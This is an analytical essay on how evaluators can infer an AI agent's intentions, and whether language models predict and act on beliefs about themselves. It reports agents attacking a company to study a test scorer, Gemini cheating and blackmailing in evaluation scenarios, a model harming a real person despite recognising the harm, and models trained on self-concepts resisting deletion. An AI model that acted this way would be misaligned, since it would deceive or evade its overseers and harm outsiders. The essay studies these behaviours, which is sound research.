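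An agent can want an outcome and cause it without intending to cause it that way. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) discusses an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The thought of it agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't know who the pedestrian is, so he doesn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over.

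In ethics, the distinction matters most in the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a bad effect if the agent intends only the good effects, doesn't use the bad one as a means, and the good outweighs the bad. The law is sometimes stricter, since indirect intent also covers side effects that were almost certain. Being locked out is just as bad for customers if the agent only foresaw it, but the team can expect the agent to behave differently than if it had intended it. The agent should not object if someone lets the customers back in without harming the release.

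### Three marks of a plan

An evaluator can use Bratman's account of plans to judge which predicted outcomes belong to an agent's plan. A plan prompts reasoning about means. Suppose an agent plans to ship by Friday and predicts that this will leave most customers unable to log in. It has to work out which bugs to fix and in what order. The lockout isn't part of its plan, because the agent doesn't have to work out how to cause it and wouldn't look for another way to keep customers out if most of them could log in after all.

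A plan also rules out options that conflict with it. The agent won't agree to spend Thursday rewriting the payment code if that would delay the release. But it can agree to a patch that restores the login page, even though the patch would prevent an effect the agent had predicted.

Finally, a plan persists until the agent has a reason to reconsider it. For example, an agent that plans to ship this week doesn't decide again every morning whether to ship.

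Persistence is probably the easiest of these to measure. In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts try to recognise intentional action from observable data alone, using five measures from information theory. One measure, which they call memory, is the mutual information between an agent's past actions and its next action. This is the amount by which knowing the past actions reduces an observer's uncertainty about the next one. They associate commitment with high memory when the agent's surroundings are of little use in predicting what it will do. An agent fits this description if it fixes the login bug on Tuesday and tests the fix on Wednesday, whatever messages arrive in between.

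An agent that mechanically alternates between two actions would score one bit, the maximum for two actions, without having any plan. Pandžić and colleagues don't treat any of their measures as sufficient by itself, and they say little in their definitions about what a plan is for. The measures might help an evaluator notice that an agent has a plan, but identifying which outcomes belong to that plan requires a different method.

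### Intention as the reason for a choice

Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Bob intends the insurance payment when he sets fire to his garage, because he would rather keep the garage if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He doesn't intend the damage to Alice's car, since he would still light the fire even if a falling tree were going to crush the car.

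The formal definition uses a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and how each depends on the others. The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. The definition needs these terms:

- π is the policy the agent follows, and π′ is an alternative it could have followed.
- U is the agent's utility, and E[U] is the utility it expects.
- Y is a set of outcome variables.
- A setting is one way that everything outside the agent's control could turn out, and W gives the settings in which each variable in Y is held fixed.

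The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of Y in the settings W if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed in W at the values π would give it]

and if no smaller choice of Y or W would also satisfy the inequality. The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes in Y for free. When the right side is at least as large, those outcomes explain why the agent preferred its own policy. Insisting on the smallest choice keeps out side effects, which could otherwise be added to Y without making any difference.

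In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm recommends videos. Half its users like comedy and half like drama. They watch anything that matches their taste or is addictive. The algorithm gets 1 unit when a user watches and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the algorithm shows everyone addictive videos and earns 1 unit per user. Showing everyone comedy would earn 0.5 on average. But if the drama fans were certain to watch as well, showing comedy would also earn 1, so the inequality holds and the algorithm intentionally causes the drama fans to watch. Comparing its policy with showing everyone drama shows that it also intentionally causes the comedy fans to watch.

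Now suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. The algorithm doesn't intentionally cause them to watch, because they would have done so no matter what it showed them.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes it can affect and that affect something it values. In a diagram of the causal model, a path has to run from the agent's decision through the outcome to its utility. An agent's intentions therefore include means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans. If someone might switch it off before it has finished, it also intends to prevent that, because it wouldn't try to if it were sure to stay on anyway.

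### What the definition changes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner proposed finding the variables an agent intends to affect by fixing an outcome and asking whether the agent would still prefer its action. For instance, a surgeon who removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer intends to affect whether the patient survives. On their account, the outcome he intends is the one he likes best among those he thinks possible, so he intends the patient to live even if the patient dies in the operation.

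An agent may be unable to influence the best possible outcome. Suppose a video recommendation algorithm earns most when users fall asleep, which it can't influence. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it intends the watch time that comes from users falling asleep, but not the watch time that its choice of videos causes. Ward and colleagues avoid this by fixing outcomes separately in each setting.

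Both definitions leave the evaluator to decide which alternatives to compare with the agent's action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs that each pay $1,000. One would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents. He values the money at 5 units, impressing his girlfriend at 3 and pleasing his parents at 2, and the effort of either job subtracts 1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, which has a total value of 7 units.

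If the alternative is staying at home, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because staying at home would be as good as working only if it also brought him both, which are together worth 8. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would earn the money either way. His intentions depend on the alternative even though his preferences stay the same, so an evaluator who says that an agent intends something should also say what the agent would otherwise have done.

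In ordinary language, people don't usually say that someone intends an unlikely outcome, although the definitions allow it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that people who buy a lottery ticket hope to win the jackpot, but it would be odd to say that they intend to. Similarly, it may be odd to say that an agent intends to ship a release that has a 30 per cent chance of shipping, even if the agent spends the week working on it.

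### Would the agent still file its fixes?

Suppose the release agent has forecast a 90 per cent chance of shipping and has filed its fixes, and nobody reacts to the forecast. The week could go in ten equally likely ways. In four, the release ships with or without the fixes, in five it ships only with them, and in one it slips regardless.

If the agent values a release at 30 units and loses 2 by filing the fixes, filing them is worth 0.9 × 30 − 2 = 25 and doing nothing is worth 12. If the release were going to ship anyway in the five cases where the fixes matter, doing nothing would be worth 27, so the agent would have no reason to file them. If it were going to ship anyway in only four of those cases, doing nothing would be worth 24, which is still less than 25. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent therefore intentionally causes the release in exactly those five cases. If a good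 score were guaranteed instead, doing nothing would still be worth 12, so the score is only a side effect.

An agent that cares only about its score may file the same fixes. Once the forecast is posted at 90 per cent, the agent's expected Brier loss is 0.09 if it files them and 0.49 if it doesn't. It intends the release too, but as a means to a good score.

A third agent may file fixes because the team told it to. The table shows whether each agent should keep filing fixes if it knows about the change in advance.

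| What the agent wants | The release will ship anyway | The forecast will count as correct whatever happens | The team withdraws its instruction to file fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| A good score | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| To follow the instruction | Continues | Continues | Stops |

Guaranteeing the release doesn't distinguish an agent that wants the release from one that wants its score, because the score depends on the release, but guaranteeing the score does. The row for the agent that follows instructions applies if the team told it to file fixes. If the team told it to get the release out, it should stop filing fixes once the release is certain, and only withdrawing the instruction will distinguish it from an agent that wants the release for its own sake. An agent that keeps filing fixes in all three cases may be doing so out of habit.

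The test needs more care when the action is the forecast itself. If the team tells an honest forecaster that the release is certain to ship, the forecaster will raise its forecast to 100 per cent, even if it was never trying to influence the release. The formal definition avoids treating this change as evidence of such an aim because it fixes the release at the results the original forecast would have produced, including the failures.

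In the case of the team whose reaction made a forecast of 90 per cent self-fulfilling, an honest agent posts 0.9, while an agent that exaggerates to improve its score posts 0.953. If the release's chance were fixed at the value each agent's forecast had produced, the honest agent would still post 0.9, but the exaggerating agent would lower its forecast. This change shows that it was exaggerating to influence the release, even though it only wanted the score.

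### Tests on trained systems

An evaluator usually can't observe an agent's causal model or its utilities. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of the definition, which depends only on whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and switches policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

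They apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so the coin was not its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with the coin in many different places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it, which suggests that it intended to get the coin.

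Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This is some evidence that it gave its first answer to get the user to seek help.

Another result shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added, in English, that they already knew how to make it, the model refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive, because it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. But the added sentence also named the explosive. The model may not have recognized what it was translating until then, or the sentence may have made it give more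 weight to avoiding harm. Ward and colleagues leave both explanations open.

The same problem could affect the release agent. The agent may take the message "the release will ship whatever you do" as a sign that someone is testing it or that the team wants it to stop. An evaluator could try several wordings and also check whether the agent stops when given equally prominent sentences that don't guarantee anything.

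### Aims that are hard to separate

Guaranteeing one outcome at a time fails when an agent has several aims and each would be reason enough to act. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he values each death at 50 units. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Under the simple test, he intends neither death. Both formal definitions avoid this mistake by letting the evaluator guarantee both deaths together.

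The release agent might file fixes both to ship the release and to reduce the number of support requests. It would then stop filing them only if the evaluator guaranteed both outcomes. With ten candidate outcomes there are 1,023 combinations to try, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking them all is infeasible in practice. Evaluators will have to choose a few plausible combinations, so they can miss an aim nobody thought of.

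Fixing outcomes together doesn't help if one aim is also a means to another. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values good grades and a job at 10 units each, and studying at -1. Good grades will get her the job. If she were guaranteed the grades, she would get the job and stop studying. If she were guaranteed only the job, she would still study for the grades. The smallest set of outcomes that would make studying pointless if guaranteed therefore contains only the grades, so the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get a job. They repair the example by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her, which separates the grades as an end from the grades as a means.

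An agent that values both the release and its forecast score is like the student, because guaranteeing the release also secures the score. To test whether an agent values the score, the team could send customers the new version another way and keep scoring the forecast by whether the official release ships. If the agent still files its fixes, it probably values the score as well.

Some side effects are even harder to separate from the means. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track. That track loops back to the main one, so the five will survive only if the trolley hits a man on the loop and stops. A model with separate variables for the collision and the man's death implies that whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death, while a model with one variable for both implies that they intend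 the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model suits someone who can't imagine the man surviving the collision.

Suppose the release agent blocks all other changes to the code while it runs the final tests, and a colleague misses her own deadline as a result. If the team gives her a separate copy of the code and the agent doesn't interfere with it, her delay was only a side effect. But if the team can't give her a copy, the agent's behaviour won't show whether it intended the delay. The team at least knows that the agent was willing to cause it, which may be enough to decide how much access the agent should have.

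### When a prediction settles the act

Sometimes a release agent files a fix because it has predicted that it will, as in theories that treat an intention as a self-fulfilling belief. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if the agent had at least one other option and expected to do no better by choosing that option. By this definition, an epileptic doesn't intend a seizure, because they have no other option. Likewise, if the prediction leaves the release agent unable to do anything except file the fix, it doesn't intend to file it.

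That conclusion seems premature, because the agent may have adopted the prediction to bring about what would follow. An evaluator can apply the test one step earlier, by asking whether the agent would have made the same prediction if it had known that the release would ship anyway. If it writes "I will now file the fix" only because such sentences are common in coding transcripts, it probably would have made the same prediction. An agent that chooses among self-fulfilling predictions by their results, as in FixDT, would have had no reason to choose that prediction.

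The timing of the information matters for ordinary plans as well. An agent that learns on Wednesday that the release is certain may finish its fixes only because it hasn't reconsidered its plan. Comparing separate runs, in which the agent does or doesn't have this information from the start, gives a cleaner result than interrupting a run halfway to provide it.

### What did the agents want in the July incident?

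In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They might have hoped to find answers to the test there, or information about the scorer, the program that would grade them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

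Its best evidence is that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. This comes close to a natural version of Ward and colleagues' test. The agents were sure of getting the answers and attacked anyway, so getting the answers can't have been their whole reason. But they also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers and fail any agent that had not used the intended method, so they may still have wanted worked solutions that would pass the check.

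METR also had AI agents read the records, including the written reasoning, of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The readers found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 showed an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. These counts do little to distinguish between the two explanations, because most agents showed both interests. When METR asked for each agent's primary motive, the readers chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier records for roughly 30 per cent.

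METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might have wanted earlier records for some purpose other than finding a solution. Its staff didn't have time to inspect the classifications in detail. They had delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. I would therefore give more weight to the agents' existing ability to produce the answers than to the 60 per cent figure.

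The agents were also wrong about the scorer. According to METR, OpenAI's version didn't check how they had obtained their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had. An observer who assumed the agents knew this would think the attack couldn't help them pass, and might look for a stranger motive. Given what the agents believed, learning about the scorer made sense as a way to pass.

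One could test this explanation by telling new copies of the agents, truthfully, that only the answer counts. Copies that wanted to pass should submit the answer and stop, while those that wanted something else, such as to help the other agents, might carry on. METR couldn't run such an experiment on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

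## Do language models act on predictions about themselves?

Theories that treat goals as self-fulfilling predictions assume that an agent makes predictions about itself and acts on them. Researchers have tested whether language models do this, but the tests bear on three different claims: that models can predict their own behaviour, that a model's picture of itself changes what it does, and that models act out whatever they take a situation to call for. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model could be very bad at predicting its own behaviour and still behave differently once told what it is.

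### Predicting one's own answers

Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues introduced the standard test of self-prediction in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned a model, training it further on a small set of examples, to predict what it would do in hypothetical cases. A sample question, given in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), presents a prompt and asks for the second character of the model's output. Binder's team then fine-tuned a different model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, whereas the two should have done equally well if only the training examples mattered. The team concluded that the first model had privileged access, or information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks.

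The comparison with an outside model is essential, because a model can describe itself correctly without privileged access to its own states. For example, one study found that a model could name its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) gave the same prompts and sentences to other models and asked them to guess the temperature. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), they did as well as the model that had written the sentence, because the text contains clues that any model can use. A model asked for a factual sentence, for instance, usually reported a low temperature.

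Later attempts to find privileged access have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict their own and each other's responses to altered prompts. Training helped a great deal, but each model learned to predict the other just as well as itself. Similarly, when a model is asked whether a sentence is grammatical, its answers predict its own probabilities no better than other models' answers do.

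By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers help other models predict what it will do next, and that they help more than explanations written by models from other families, even stronger ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews another experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned models to weigh the features of each option by randomly chosen amounts. The models' reports of those weights correlated with the real ones at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For models without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. But the fine-tuned models may have stored the weights as facts during training and looked them up later, as someone can know their own blood type.

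*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a modest explanation for such results, which is that a model may predict itself better than others can because it shares its own learned concepts, without being aware of how it processes anything. It matters more to an evaluator whether models can predict their own consequential behaviour, which is very different from predicting the second character of an output.

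### A theory of AI assistants in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the broadest test of this kind, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure, cheating on a task and breaking policy while working as an agent. Their twelve entries were six small or mid-sized models, entered once each, and three leading models, entered both with and without reasoning.

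Each evaluation has many conditions. In the pushback test, the conditions are academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model dropped a correct answer in each subject when a user objected. They then asked for predictions of these rates and checked whether the predictions rose and fell with the actual rates.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
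|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, given that same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
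| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. A model's predictions fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 for other models, 0.27 for itself). The data did not show that the three leading models were any better at this than the small ones.

On cheating, the models had little to know about themselves in particular, because about nine tenths of the reliable variation is common to all of them. On the policy tests, nearly all of the variation is specific to each model, yet self-prediction still reached only 0.11 and 0.22. It did better there than the question about AI agents in general, which hints at real self-knowledge, but the average of other models' predictions about themselves did just as well, at 0.24 and 0.21. The policy tests are also the hardest to predict, because the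 models saw only the opening of a long interaction.

Imitation fits these results better than the rival explanations do. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned from text how AI assistants behave, and describe themselves accordingly. If the release agent reports that it rarely marks a bug as fixed before running the tests, its report may describe what well-behaved coding agents are supposed to do.

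Developers can train a model on records of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, which learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the gains didn't carry over to other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour. The same problem arises when a team reads a forecast and reacts to it, except that here the forecaster itself changes. A self-description would be a fixed point if it were still correct after the training that produced it.

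### How agents forecast their own work

*AgentTime* (2026) tested agents' predictions about their own work, which is closer to what the release agent does every Monday. Three agents estimated how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, and then did the tasks in separate runs without a time limit. Most estimates were too high: 83 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 66 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's and 63 per cent of Fable 5.1's. People usually underestimate how long their own work will take. A plausible guess is that the agents were estimating how long a person would take, which would be another case of answering from general knowledge.

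Agents overestimate their chances of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded at only 22 per cent of their tasks. Estimates made before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made after finishing it, though the difference was not always significant. Agents gave the most accurate probabilities when told to look for bugs in the work. Coding agents can also predict how much text they will process during a task, but *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports only modest correlations between the predicted and actual amounts.

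Because of these errors, an evaluator has to rule out ordinary overconfidence before inferring a goal from inflated forecasts. If the release agent posts an 80 per cent chance of shipping every week and the release ships half the time, the agent may be exaggerating to encourage the team. But agents with no audience to influence are often this overconfident, so the inflated forecasts alone are poor evidence that it wants the release to ship.

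### How a good predictor misjudges its own next step

Even a model that predicted its training data perfectly would still make some errors in predicting itself. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, study the simplest kind of agent built from a predictor, which at each step does whatever it predicts a successful agent would do.

One error is auto-suggestive delusion, which an earlier paper by Pedro Ortega and colleagues described. For example, an expert trader might know whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and always buy or sell accordingly. A model trained on records of the trades and profits, but not of what the trader knew, correctly learns that the trader's purchases are always profitable. When the model trades, it can only guess whether to buy, but once it has bought, it treats its own purchase as evidence that the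 price will rise. It therefore expects every purchase to be profitable, although only half of them are.

The release agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it learned from transcripts in which engineers wrote "the login bug is fixed" only after running tests, but the transcripts leave out the tests. The agent writes the sentence because it is a likely next line, then treats it as evidence that the bug is fixed. Its team would receive a false report, even though no part of the agent aimed to deceive them.

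Predictor-policy incoherence is a mistake about the agent's own future acts. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. The best plan is to pick three diamonds, which always wins. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and opening with a diamond but later picking a heart always loses.

Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. A random player who opens with a diamond has one chance in four of adding two more, so the probability that a winner opened with a diamond is

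(½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3

A model that imitates winners therefore opens with a heart two times in three. If it opened with a diamond, it would play two more, because every winner who opened that way did. Playing three diamonds is the best plan, but the model usually avoids it because it predicts that its later moves will come from a worse player than itself.

Retraining the model on its own successful games corrects this. In the new records, every player who opens with a diamond finishes with diamonds, so the opening is no longer a sign of a bad player. The figures below come from applying Douglas and colleagues' rule repeatedly to this game.

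| Player | Chance of opening with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the original records | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model that imitates the winners among them | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of training on its own wins | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process eventually leads to the best policy in games with finitely many states and steps, provided the model starts with some chance of taking every action. Retraining also removes the trader's delusion, because the new records include what happens after the model's own uninformed guesses.

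Their experiments agree, though they use very small models. In one, a model learned to open a padlock from experts who knew the code, which the model couldn't see. Training on its own attempts made the model much less wrong about what it was achieving, cutting the measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but its rate of finding the code rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. In noughts and crosses, a model that imitated winners and moved first raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 over two rounds. The measure of incoherence fell and then rose again, which is consistent with the theory because it guarantees coherence only in the limit.

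Today's assistants are trained extensively on their own outputs, so these errors are probably smaller in them. Where the errors persist, they can hide an agent's goal. An agent that wants to ship a release might avoid a two-day repair because it predicts that it would give up halfway, as engineers in its training data usually did. An evaluator who knew that the repair was the best route might then conclude that the agent didn't care about shipping.

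### Changing what a model takes itself to be

In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave an AI assistant a goal and a choice between taking a harmful action and being shut down, which would stop it from helping with the goal. Changing the description of the assistant's identity in its system prompt (its standing instructions) altered its choices about as much as changing the goal did.

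Instruction following could explain much of this. Models learn to do what a system prompt implies, and the line "you are the whole family of models, not this one conversation" can sound like advice about what to protect. An experiment without such a prompt would be more convincing.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, come close to providing one. They fine-tuned five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 1,200 short dialogues that define what "I" refers to. In one version, "I" refers to the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. In others, it refers to the running process, the whole family of related models, the objective or the model's preferences. The dialogues also specify when that thing continues and when it ends. Another model checked that they contain no wishes, value judgements or intended actions.

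Hao and Ho then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these things and keep the rest, without making the model's work worse. Every version was more likely than the original models to reject the proposal that would end its own "I".

| What "I" refers to | Rise in rejecting the proposal that ends it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The running process | 52 |
| The weights | 45 |
| The family of models | 27 |
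| The preferences | 24 |
| The objective | 8 |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models became more willing to give up things they had not learned to call "I", so they had not become more protective in general. When a proposal would delete the model but leave an identical copy running elsewhere, the versions that could exist in several copies accepted it 74 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the original models. When the replacement was unrelated, they accepted it 13 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the original models.

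A model that has learned to say "I am my weights" may predict that such a being would refuse to have its weights deleted, and answer accordingly. But a stable goal also explains this pattern. If the models already tended to preserve themselves, the training would only have changed their belief about what there was to preserve. This would imply that they accept deletion when a copy survives, as they do. These choices therefore don't let us separate the models' beliefs from their goals.

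A third possibility is that the model is imitating fiction, in which many machines say what they are and then resist being switched off. One could test this by training a model on the same statements about another system and asking what should happen to that system. If the model defended the other system's weights as firmly as its own, it would be reasoning about what counts as a loss, and no prediction about itself would be needed to explain its behavior.

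Whichever explanation is right, text that expresses no preference can change a model's choices. *The Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which Hao and Ho also cite, reports that training models to claim they are conscious changed their stated preferences about shutdown, monitoring and autonomy. These results make it more plausible that the stories people write about AI systems influence how those systems behave, but neither experiment used such stories. Hao and Ho's models only picked options in imagined scenarios, and each version came from a single training run. Nobody has shown that these models would act to protect their weights if they could.

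### Acting out what the situation seems to call for

Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reports that noticing a test can make a model behave worse. Evaluators often worry about the opposite effect, that a model will behave well because it has noticed a test. The researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro in three sets of contrived scenarios. In the first, the model is given office tasks that conflict with ethics, such as completing patient records before an audit when some of the data is missing. In the second, it has to guess a secret number from unreliable hints but could open the file that contains the number. The third is a well-known story in which an AI learns that an executive is about to erase it and is having an affair.

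Another model read Gemini's full reasoning and judged what Gemini thought was going on. Gemini acted unethically less often than it did overall when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, and more often when it took it for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. Judging by the published chart, it still misbehaved in about a quarter of the runs where it suspected a safety test. In one of these runs, it recognised an ethics test, falsified the data anyway and called the set-up "an incredibly clever puzzle".

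A stable goal of survival does not explain the blackmail well. An AI that wanted to survive would have little reason to blackmail anyone in a story it believed was fictional, yet Gemini misbehaved more when it believed that. Simple instruction following is also a poor explanation for Gemini's behavior in the number game, because the prompt explicitly told it not to cheat and it often looked at the answer anyway. Gemini could still have been following what it took to be the real instruction, to find the trick.

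The remaining explanations, imitation and prediction, are hard to tell apart here. Gemini's reasoning included the statement that the point of many such scenarios is for the AI to blackmail the user. This is a prediction about what the scenario's designer wants, and it requires no information about Gemini's own tendencies. The study therefore supports the claim that models do what seems to be expected in a situation, but gives much less support to the idea that they act on a model of themselves.

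Google DeepMind's team stress that they haven't shown that the reading causes the behaviour. An experiment that changes the reading would be better evidence, and *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies* reports a similar one. An automated investigator removed phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from scenarios in which Gemini had sabotaged its task, and Gemini then did so less often. Those phrases could make a scenario feel like a game, but removing them may also have changed what Gemini thought it was allowed to do.

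The model might also settle on an action first and then find a description of the situation that excuses it. Google DeepMind's team doubt this, because a model that blackmails someone fails the test whatever it was thinking. But the model could make excuses without trying to persuade anyone. If training rewarded whatever reasoning led to finished tasks, adopting convenient beliefs about the situation could have become a habit.

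The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found signs of this when it investigated an incident from July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the moment when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was about to take an action that would harm someone outside its task. They added increasing evidence that the person was real, then either let the model continue or stopped it and asked about the person. As the evidence increased, Mythos 5 more often answered that the action would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but when allowed to continue, it took the action just as often.

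If the model's reading of the situation had been driving its behaviour, the two should have changed together. Järviniemi and colleagues think motivated reasoning is a likely explanation, and point out that the model often gave bad arguments for believing the person was simulated. Another possibility is that the model forms one view when asked and a different one, or none, during a long task. In many of the runs where models went ahead, they never mentioned harm to real people in their reasoning.

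These results concern different models, so they don't contradict each other. But they mean an evaluator shouldn't accept "it thought it was a game" as an explanation just because the agent wrote that in its reasoning. The explanation becomes credible if making the situation look more or less like a game changes what the agent does.

### What is "I would not do that" worth?

Suppose the team asks its release agent whether it would ever mark a failing test to be skipped to ship a release, and the agent replies, "I would not do that." The reply is very weak evidence of what the agent would do. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions of their own harmful behaviour were on average 15 percentage points lower than their answers to the same question about AI agents in general. In some tests, the models predicted almost no harmful behaviour from themselves, regardless of what they went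 on to do. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) examined models individually and found that, for several traits, the self-report statements a model agreed with more strongly generally went with behaviour that showed less of the trait.

A denial carries almost no information if nearly every agent would give it. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of agents like this one would never skip a failing test. If 99 per cent of those agents say "I would not", and so do 95 per cent of the agents that would skip one, the denial raises the probability that this agent is safe only from 80 to about 81 per cent. An admission is far more informative, because with the same figures, an agent that says "I might" has a 56 per cent chance of being one that would skip the test, up from 20 per cent.

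The team would do better to put the agent in that position in a realistic test and see what it does. If the team can't do this, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model, or showing the agent the exact situation and asking what capable AI agents in general would do. The agent's answer about AI agents in general is about as accurate as its answer about itself, and less flattering.

An agent that says "I would not do that" may be making a decision, although the discussion so far treats the statement as a prediction. A colleague who says it is usually making a promise, and people judge a promise by whether she keeps it. The experiments provide little evidence about whether agents keep such promises. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often took an action that they said, when asked, would cause harm. But the researchers asked in separate copies of the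 run, so the copy that acted had never said anything. Making the statement first might have changed what the models did, since Hao and Ho changed models' choices by training them on statements about themselves. The team could test this by asking the release agent for its answer at the start of some weeks and not others, and comparing how often it skips a failing test.

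## Which restrictions should govern attribution?

Even a well-designed test only records what an agent did. An evaluator also needs rules for inferring from that record what the agent believes or wants. Philosophers have proposed general rules for interpreting people in this way, but interpreting an agent that can change the outcomes it predicts requires stricter ones.

### Charity

Donald Davidson imagined someone who has to interpret a stranger's language from scratch. In an example he took from W. V. Quine, the stranger says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit runs past. What he says depends on what the word means and on what he believes he is seeing, and the interpreter knows neither. She starts by assuming that he believes what she would believe in his place, that there is a rabbit.

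According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, this principle of charity has two parts. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons more or less logically, and that he is mostly right about things in plain view. But she attributes a false belief to him if his history makes that more reasonable.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, widened the problem to include desires. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He answered that a correct interpretation has to satisfy six principles reasonably well.

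| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation of Karl | Example for the release agent |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | He believes and desires what he ought to, given his life so far | An agent that has read the test results believes them |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | It files a fix because it expects the fix to help with something it wants |
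| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to expect one another to be truthful | The agent and the team both expect the forecast to be sincere |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meaning of his sentences | "80 per cent" means the same thing every Monday |
| Manifestation | What he says normally shows what he believes, unless he has a reason for deception or secrecy | The forecast shows the agent's credence if it has no reason to exaggerate |
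| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same in his language as in ours | A credence of 0.8 inside the agent matches what the team means by "80 per cent" |

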